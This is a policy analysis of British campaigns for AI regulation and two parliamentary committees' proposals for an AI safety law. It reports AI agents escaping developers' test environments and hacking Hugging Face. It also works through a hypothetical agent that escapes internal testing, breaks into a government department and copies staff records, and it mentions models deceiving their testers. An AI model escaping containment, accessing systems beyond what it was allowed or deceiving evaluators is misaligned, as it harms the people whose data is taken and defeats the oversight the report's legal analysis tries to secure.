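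Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, was more successful than ControlAI's. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, which produced perhaps five to ten of its signatories. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because climate change was a familiar issue by 2005, whereas few MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began. But it suggests that ministers respond more readily when much of the public is already asking for what campaigners want.

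### Marches and direct action

PauseAI held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, two months before its open letter. Demonstrators staged a mock trial of the company over its Seoul commitments, with a judge and jury. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls it the group's biggest protest so far. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people, but Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says a few dozen came.

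The next march, in February 2026, was several times larger because PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised it together. The two groups walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with artists, environmentalists and a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple. Pull the Plug has since grown to about 300 members. Its October actions included interrupting a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report.

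PauseAI and Pull the Plug held separate marches in the autumn. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put turnout at PauseAI's November march in the hundreds, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put it at roughly 1,000. More than 30 organisations, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion, supported Pull the Plug's march on 5 December, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that campaigners against data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

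| Date | Organiser | Reported turnout | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen | Google DeepMind should keep its Seoul commitments |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, according to Pull the Plug | Company heads should publicly support a pause; citizens' assemblies should decide how AI develops |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or roughly 1,000 | Companies should stop developing frontier models |
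| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | "People-led regulation" and a pause in building data centres |

These marches have grown quickly but are still very small by London standards. News about AI seems to have attracted more people than the organisers' own efforts. About 100 volunteers a week were joining PauseAI worldwide after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and 681 joined in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

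PauseAI and Pull the Plug disagree about tactics. Emma, a bartender who helped disrupt the Nvidia dinner, wanted to show people that they could make technology executives uncomfortable and get some answers. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, considers disruptive direct action such as blocking roads "extremely counterproductive" because it would let AI companies portray their critics as criminals. The dinner protest produced a video clip for Instagram, but no executive is known to have given an answer. Pull the Plug also has an accountability problem, because its organisers will not name its main backer, who they say works in the AI industry.

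#### The hunger strike

On 5 September 2025, a week after the open letter, Michael Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, had started one outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco a few days earlier. Denys Sheremet soon joined Trazzi in London. Trazzi and Sheremet wanted Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after a week because he had nearly fainted, and Sheremet continued for about two weeks. Hassabis made no such statement at the time.

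Hassabis came close to this in January 2026, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to the Labour peer Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The strikers may have helped prompt interviewers to put the question to company heads. But his answer committed him to little, since few people expected every company and country to agree, and Google went on releasing models.

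### Organising by Google DeepMind's staff

Employees can put more pressure on a developer than demonstrators can, because the developer needs their work. At Google DeepMind they have organised mainly over military uses of AI. In May 2024 about 200 of them signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Financial Times reported that by April about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping the promise and to its work for the Israeli government.

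A union would give staff at AI developers less control over who may buy their employer's models than they might hope. If an employer refuses to recognise a union that has enough support, a public body called the Central Arbitration Committee can order it to do so, but the order obliges the employer to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. The law also protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about matters connected with their employment. A strike against a military contract might not be protected unless the staff could present it as a dispute about the work managers had assigned them.

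Their informal power is probably greater, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work with a competitor. This gives a company reason to listen to them before they leave. Neither the letter nor the union drive is known to have ended a contract.

### The dispute over present and future harms

Most of these campaigners want Parliament to pass a law, but they disagree about what it should cover. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI says his proposed ban on superintelligence is "not about AI in general, which is vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". He defines superintelligence as fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also argues that slowing down would do nothing to remove the danger. On this view, a broad AI law could pass and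 still leave the most important problem unsolved. A narrow law also has a political advantage, because most businesses that use AI would have no reason to oppose it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute focuses first on people already affected by AI. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He said no regulator was responsible for AI in recruitment or in much of the benefits system, and school regulators had no explicit power over classroom technology. He expected the government's promised bill to deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's", making it too narrow to manage the effects of systems like ChatGPT. He also regretted that AISI had dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda when ministers renamed it.

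ControlAI's statement praises specialised AI, and a Labour supporter of the campaign argued in LabourList that a law aimed only at the most powerful systems would let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". Many of the harms that worry the Ada Lovelace Institute come from such tools. For example, a program that scans CVs can reject good candidates because of their sex or race, even if it is far from superintelligent.

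Some critics also think that talk of extinction distracts people from these problems. Professor Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster who appeared beside Birtwistle, told the committee that people get "a little distracted" by artificial general intelligence from what makes AI different, which is how convincingly it can pass for a human. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It does not show whether ministers can address both, since parliamentary time and AISI's budget are limited.

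The two groups overlap despite this argument. Baroness Kidron, who led the peers' copyright campaign, signed both PauseAI's letter and ControlAI's statement. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners did not have to choose between them. Data centres have made cooperation easier, because people worried about extinction or local water supplies can object to the same building. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centres, a rural conservation charity's supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000.

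#### Musicians, writers and newspapers

The creative industries have run the best-resourced campaign against AI developers. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the government's copyright consultation, national and regional newspapers carried the same "Make It Fair" message on their front pages. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album whose track titles spelled out a demand that the government not "legalise music theft to benefit AI companies".

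These campaigners had advantages that PauseAI lacks. They could point to an identifiable loss, their members included some of the most famous people in the country, and the newspapers that covered the story supported them. They also had a specific government proposal to oppose. About 11,500 people and organisations answered the consultation on it, and only about 3% of those who used the online form supported the government's opt-out plan. Ministers could hardly ignore such a one-sided result, even though people who answer consultations are not representative of the public.

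### What the polls show

Campaigners often cite polling by YouGov. City AM reported in September 2025 that nearly four in five people in Britain supported a new AI regulator, 96% wanted audits of powerful systems, and 90% wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models. It also reported that 95% wanted someone to have the power to shut down unsafe AI, and that only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. The newspaper did not say who paid for the research, how many people responded or what they were asked.

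ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of more than 2,300 British adults in January 2025. In the poll, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, 60% supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 9% trusted technology company heads to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. YouGov is reputable and the sample is large enough, but the wording of the questions is a bigger concern. Few people would tell a pollster that companies should release products without showing that they are safe. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a drawback, such as British users waiting longer for new models.

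The figures above 90% may not represent all adults. A fair number of people usually answer "don't know" when asked about an unfamiliar policy, so 96% support for audits among all adults would be surprising. YouGov may have asked only people who already favoured a regulator, in which case a campaigner who quotes "96% of Brits" would be exaggerating.

A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also found strong support for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute is not neutral, since it too wants more regulation, but it is independent of ControlAI and does not share its focus on extinction. Of the 3,513 people surveyed across the United Kingdom in late 2024, 72% said they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. And 88% thought it important that the government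 or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The evidence of public support for a ban on superintelligence is weaker, since it depends more on how people understand an unfamiliar term.

People can support a policy without basing their vote on it. Each month the polling company Ipsos asks people to name the most important issues facing Britain, without giving them a list. Throughout 2025 the usual answers were immigration, the economy and the health service, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. The alarming news of autumn 2026 may have changed this somewhat. Miller said that handing out leaflets in Brixton had never been easier, though many people who stopped to talk were worried about schoolchildren's thinking skills and sloppy office work. Until AI changes many people's votes, a minister can agree with the majority and still delay legislation with little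 political risk.

### Which decisions changed

The creative industries had the clearest success, helping to make ministers drop their preference for the opt-out. Nobody can say how much the campaign contributed compared with the consultation or the defeats in the Lords. Opponents of the Iver data centre also got results, by going to court. Both groups were resisting something that needed a decision from ministers, whereas the extinction-focused groups want ministers to start something new, which is usually harder.

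Burnham did adopt one idea from the letter of 11 September, which had asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement on superintelligence. He announced his G20 plan later that month. The timing suggests the letter may have influenced him, but heads of AI companies were also calling for international cooperation, and the presidency was an obvious opportunity. He proposed shared principles, whereas the signatories wanted a ban.

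ControlAI's influence on select committees is also hard to separate from its supporters' existing views. Of the ten members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights who attended the hearing with Birtwistle, four appear on ControlAI's list: Sobel, Lord Alton, Afzal Khan and Sir Desmond Swayne. The following September the committee called for a comprehensive AI law. ControlAI's briefings may have made these members more receptive to this, or ControlAI may have found parliamentarians who were already worried. The committee's recommendations went well beyond superintelligence and drew at least as much on witnesses who spoke about discrimination and privacy.

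ControlAI's preparation let its allies act quickly when AI became front-page news. Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill on 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned. A backbencher starting that day would have needed weeks to find a lawyer, draft a bill and recruit supporters from several parties, and by then MPs might have turned to other issues.

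## Proposals for a binding AI safety law, and the objections

Polls suggest that most people in Britain want the government to regulate AI, but they don't show what a law should require. Two parliamentary committees made detailed proposals in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one law for every kind of AI, from recruitment software to superintelligence. The Business Committee wants a law aimed mainly at the developers of the most dangerous systems. Neither has drafted a bill, so ministers would still have to decide how far a law would apply outside Britain.

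### The Human Rights Committee's proposal

The Joint Committee on Human Rights held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions before it reported on 14 September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee's examples of low-risk uses include shopping and planning social events. A company would need official approval before supplying or using a system that posed a high risk to human rights.

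Companies that design, adapt or use an AI system would have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks. Their duties would depend on their role and on how serious the risk was. This is meant to address contracts in which developers pass liability to their customers. The committee also wants clearer rules on automated decisions, so that an employer could not satisfy the law by having a manager approve whatever the system recommends.

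The bill would ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation and software that infers people's emotions. The committee's report goes further and recommends a ban on developing or supplying "very powerful AI systems" that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". It gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. The committee did not mention this recommendation in its press announcement.

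The wording could cover more than those examples suggest. AI agents have already escaped from several developers' test environments, so a lawyer could argue that some existing models can evade control. The committee wants a public consultation on the exact prohibitions. It would have to settle whether the ban covers only future systems or also products already on sale.

A single independent regulator would enforce the law. Mondaq reports that the regulator could test systems, stop a launch, order a company to withdraw a product, and order remedies for individuals without an expensive court case. The committee also wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. Both bodies would then test AI, so ministers would have to divide the work between them.

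### The Business Committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. In plain words, they are:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law entitles the state to examine a model.
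3. Developers can make claims about safety without anyone independent checking them.
4. Controls are too weak on how developers train a model, contain it and use it inside the company.
5. A developer can release a high-risk system without first producing evidence that it is safe.
6. Developers do not have to report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or stop unsafe development or an unsafe release.
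8. The law demands too little extra care before a release that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI may be unable to establish who is responsible or to get compensation.
10. Staff who report dangers have too little protection.

The lack of a definition of acceptable risk affects most of the other gaps, because a regulator that could stop a model would need a rule for when to do so. The committee thinks ministers should set the limits, since they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. Ministers will find it hard to set them. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A limit on how much a model may help an untrained person make a virus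 would probably be easier to write than one on loss of control.

The gap on internal use matters more now that companies use AI to build their next models. A developer could run its most capable system for months before selling it, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that period. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee therefore wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would also trigger a new assessment.

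The committee doubts that one kind of rule would be enough, so it suggests combining specific regulations with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would resemble British workplace safety law, which requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, without listing every dangerous machine. Such a duty could cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they had done enough.

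### How the two proposals differ

| | Human Rights Committee | Business Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who would regulate | One new AI regulator for the whole economy, with AISI on a statutory footing | A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI |
| Whom the law would bind | Those who design, supply or use AI, according to their role and the risk | Mainly developers of designated high-risk systems |
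| Power to stop a model | Refuse approval, prohibit a launch or order withdrawal; ban AI that could evade human control | Pause training or testing, delay or prohibit release, suspend a service |

The regulator proposed by the Human Rights Committee would intervene mainly when a company wanted to supply or use a system, whereas the Business Committee's could intervene during training. The Business Committee's approach is therefore better suited to a model that is dangerous before it has any customers. The Human Rights Committee's bill would do more for someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool, but it would also affect many more businesses, which would probably make it harder to pass.

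Parliament could combine the two committees' proposals, since both include a new regulator, compulsory access to powerful models and a power to stop them. But a minister who wanted a quick bill would have good reason to start with the Business Committee's version, which would leave most ordinary uses of AI to existing regulators for now.

### What ministers have said

The government missed its 14 November deadline to answer the Human Rights Committee. Three days later, human rights and technology organisations wrote to Andy Burnham to complain. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) expresses their concern that the delay might reflect an approach that "systematically overlooks" the effects of AI on human rights.

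When the report came out, Alex Sobel, who chairs the Human Rights Committee, criticised the government for moving too slowly. He argued that in such a fast-moving industry, a government that waits to see what happens will notice the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

Ministers have until January to answer the Business Committee. The best guide so far to their answer is an interview the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC in early December. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that no single country could legislate for technology developed in the United States and, a little later, in China. The day before the interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds said Britain could lose access to frontier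 models if it forced developers to do so. He thought people perhaps wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps.

Narayan (2026) had told Liam Byrne in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Reynolds did not formally rule out any of these interventions, but his argument applies directly to compulsory testing, which both committees want.

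### A worked case: an agent enters a government system

Suppose an American developer with an office and customers in London trains a new model in Texas. It does not offer the model to AISI or to anyone else in Britain. During an internal test, an agent running on the model escapes onto the internet, enters a British government department's computer system and copies staff records.

#### Under present law

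Under British law, the developer has no general duty to tell AISI, the department or the police. The department would have to tell the ICO within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to warn its staff if the risk to them was high. But it would have to notice the intrusion first, and it might not discover who was responsible.

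The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows how difficult it can be to identify who is behind an attack. Burnham said its speed and nature pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. An escaped agent might look much like a criminal's agent from the outside. Investigators could quickly tell which it was if the developer volunteered its logs. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not solve this problem, because its reporting duties fall on organisations that suffer attacks and not on a developer whose agent carries one out.

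The ICO could demand documents if British data protection law applied to the developer's handling of the records. The company would probably dispute this, saying that an internal test in Texas had nothing to do with its British customers. The police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers attacks from abroad on computers in Britain. But the basic hacking offence requires a person who intended to gain access and knew they had no permission, and there may be no such person in this case. The police would also need American help to get documents held in Texas, which can take months. The Business Committee could ask the company for the same documents, but its orders have no force abroad.

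Nobody in Britain could halt the testing. The department could disconnect its system, and the National Cyber Security Centre could warn other organisations. British ministers would have to persuade either the developer to stop or the US government to intervene, which it might be able to do, judging by its June order to Anthropic.

#### Under the two proposals

The outcome would depend mainly on which models Parliament chose to cover. If a company's duties began only when it offered a model in Britain, the law would not cover this model. If they applied to every frontier model of any company doing business in Britain, the regulator could at least give the developer a lawful order.

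With that wider definition, the Human Rights Committee's law would require the developer to submit the model to AISI. The law might still let the company run its own tests first, so Parliament would need to specify when the duty began. According to Mondaq, the regulator would keep a public record of incidents and could investigate. The regulator could later refuse to let the company sell the model in Britain. Its power to withdraw products would be of little use against an unreleased model, but the ban on uncontrollable AI might apply because it covers development.

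The Business Committee's law fits the case better. The developer would have to report the incident, and the regulator could require it to give independent evaluators access and order it to pause testing. But these duties would apply to systems designated as high-risk, and officials cannot designate a model they don't know about. Parliament could set a test that companies apply themselves, such as the amount of computing used in training, and require them to notify the regulator of any model that meets it. Peter Kyle's 2024 pledge included a similar duty to announce plans for very capable systems.

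If the developer ignored an order, the regulator couldn't send inspectors to Texas, but it could fine the company or stop it from selling its other products in Britain. The Act would have to authorise such a ban explicitly, because a judge might otherwise consider it disproportionate to suspend a safe chatbot over a different model.

### Whether Britain can bind foreign companies

Most frontier developers are foreign, and Reynolds said that a country with rules but "no one to regulate" was as badly off as one with all the companies and no rules.

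Part of the reply is that a country can set conditions for access to its own market. British data protection and online safety law already apply to foreign companies that serve British users. A developer that wants British customers, staff and government contracts has something to lose by disobeying. Google DeepMind would find the law particularly hard to avoid because it is based in London.

Australia, which has fewer than half as many people as Britain, plans to impose binding rules on foreign frontier companies. Piper Alderman describes a parliamentary committee's proposals to give evaluators "employee-like access" to developers' systems. The committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. One thorough examination by AISI might then satisfy several countries, which would give developers more reason to accept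 it.

Britain has limited bargaining power. Anthropic's British sales have presumably grown a great deal since the CMA looked at them in 2024, but a global company could still give up the British market if a law threatened its most valuable model. Its withdrawal would hurt Britain too, because British businesses increasingly depend on AI products and Anthropic is building an assistant for the government's website. Companies would therefore be more likely to believe a threat of fines or exclusion from public contracts than a threat to ban their products.

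The reply is weakest for Chinese developers that do no business in Britain. British law could regulate a London company that used a Chinese model, but it could not make the developer in China report an incident.

### Investment and the American reaction

Some lawyers and businesses worry that excessive regulation could push technology companies towards countries with fewer restrictions, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) argue in *AI & Human Rights*. The paper also reports a warning from Patrick Gibbs of Epiphany Dynamics that small firms could face "compliance costs designed for a completely different category of company". This objection is stronger against the Human Rights Committee's law, which would cover the whole economy, than against the Business Committee's. Parliament could reduce the problem in either law by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties.

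Not every developer opposes regulation. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules that would include independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the biggest companies. TechRadar points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of independent testing more easily than their smaller competitors, so OpenAI also has a commercial motive.

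The Business Committee argues that regulation would help growth because people adopt technology that they trust. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this is the possible benefit of AI, not of regulating it. The committee also hopes that Britain could export AI assurance, meaning services that test and check AI systems. This is plausible given AISI's reputation, but customers might be just as willing to buy these services from a country without an AI safety law.

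The American reaction is a more serious worry. The Associated Press reports that in September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A year earlier, he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

Some of Britain's economic plans depend on American goodwill. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The United States suspended the deal that December, reportedly because of disputes over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

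The suspension supports both sides of the argument. The United States was evidently willing to use a technology agreement to get concessions on other subjects, and it might do so again over an AI law. But Britain had already postponed its AI bill, partly to avoid upsetting Washington according to press reports, and the delay did not protect the deal.

Britain had no compulsory testing when AISI missed Claude Mythos 5.1. Reynolds could reply that a law might cause AISI to lose access to many more models. This seems the best of the practical objections, and nobody can disprove it in advance. Ministers could take less risk by starting with incident reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic have told MPs they could accept, and adding compulsory access later. But a reporting law would not give AISI access to a model before something went wrong.

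### Specialist knowledge and the speed of change

Ludlam and her colleagues think a single regulator could lack the knowledge to supervise AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Hospitals already have their own regulators, whose instructions a new body might contradict. The lawyers suggest that the new body would have to work closely with existing regulators and take a separate approach to each sector.

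This would be a good reason not to let one body supervise every use of AI, but it is a much weaker reason not to have a regulator for frontier models. Whether a model can deceive its testers or help someone design a virus is a question about the model itself, and no hospital or financial regulator has the specialists to answer it. An AI regulator could check the model, while the medical regulator checked whether a hospital was using it properly. Witnesses also told the Human Rights Committee that, under the present division between regulators, people often did not know where to complain.

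Another objection is that the law would become outdated as the technology changes. The AI minister told the Human Rights Committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit future conditions, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Ludlam and her colleagues add that AI products keep changing after their release. To allow for such changes, the Human Rights Committee would leave the details to codes of practice that the regulator can update, and the Business Committee would have officials reassess a system after a material change. Unelected officials would then make many of the important decisions, so Parliament would need some way to review them.

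### Models that nobody can recall

The Business Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which businesses find cheap and easy to adopt and no regulator can recall. If a law slowed only closed American models, some users might switch to Chinese ones with fewer safeguards.

A company can suspend a closed model after an accident, but officials can usefully stop an open-weight release only before it happens. This is a reason to check models earlier when they come from developers that Britain can regulate. The committee therefore treats irreversible releases as a gap that needs its own safeguards. Such a rule would have practical relevance, because Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published the weights of some models.

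The rule would not stop a release in China. The government could still hold British companies responsible for hosting or selling access to a dangerous open-weight model, and could punish people who misuse one. Criminals running a copy on their own computers would be much harder to catch. Against them, Britain would depend mainly on better cyber defences and on any warning AISI could give from its tests of closed models, which have usually been some months more advanced than open-weight ones.

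### Whether an international agreement should come first

Burnham wants common international principles before a British law, but the Business Committee wants ministers to pursue both at once. It has asked them to publish their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months of its report, with milestones and named ministers, and to assess the options for a treaty. According to SCL, the committee emphasises that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

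Britain's record on an existing treaty supports the Human Rights Committee's case for an AI bill. In September 2024 the government signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding international agreement on AI. More than two years later, it has not ratified the convention, which is not yet in force. The committee wants a timetable for ratification and thinks its proposed bill should implement the convention. Countries usually need domestic law to implement such agreements, so a British bill would be useful even if the international negotiations succeeded.

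Developers could not escape an international agreement by choosing another country, as they could a British law. This advantage matters most for a pause in training, which a company would resist if its foreign competitors could continue. It matters less for incident reporting, because a developer that tells Britain about an escaped agent reveals little to competitors, especially if the regulator keeps the technical details confidential.

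### What Britain could gain from foreign laws

Ministers could also rely on foreign laws, the strongest of which are the European Union's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules against developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

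The American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. New York's legislators first passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated one closer to California's law. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

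Britain already gets some benefit from the EU and Californian laws. Developers generally sell the same model in many countries, so a fault that the Commission makes a company fix in Europe would probably disappear in Britain too. Anyone in Britain can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish. AISI could use them to check whether a developer was doing what it had promised, and British taxpayers would not have to pay for a new regulator.

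The escaped agent shows the limits of this approach. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission and the developer could argue about which kind of test this was. In California, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count, but only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied British staff records and hurt nobody might not count as a critical safety incident.

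Even if the developer did report the incident, the report would go to officials in Brussels or California. SB 53 lets California officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. State laws also may not last, since Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them.

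Britain would gain more by using foreign laws to reduce the cost of complying with its own. The Human Rights Committee thinks the EU's AI Act could be a useful starting point for developers' duties. A British regulator could accept the safety report a developer had already prepared for the AI Office, and require extra work only where AISI found something missing. This would answer much of the objection about cost, at least for developers that sell in Europe. Sharing reports would not help with a model like Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations, so a British law would need a separate rule for models not on sale in Europe.
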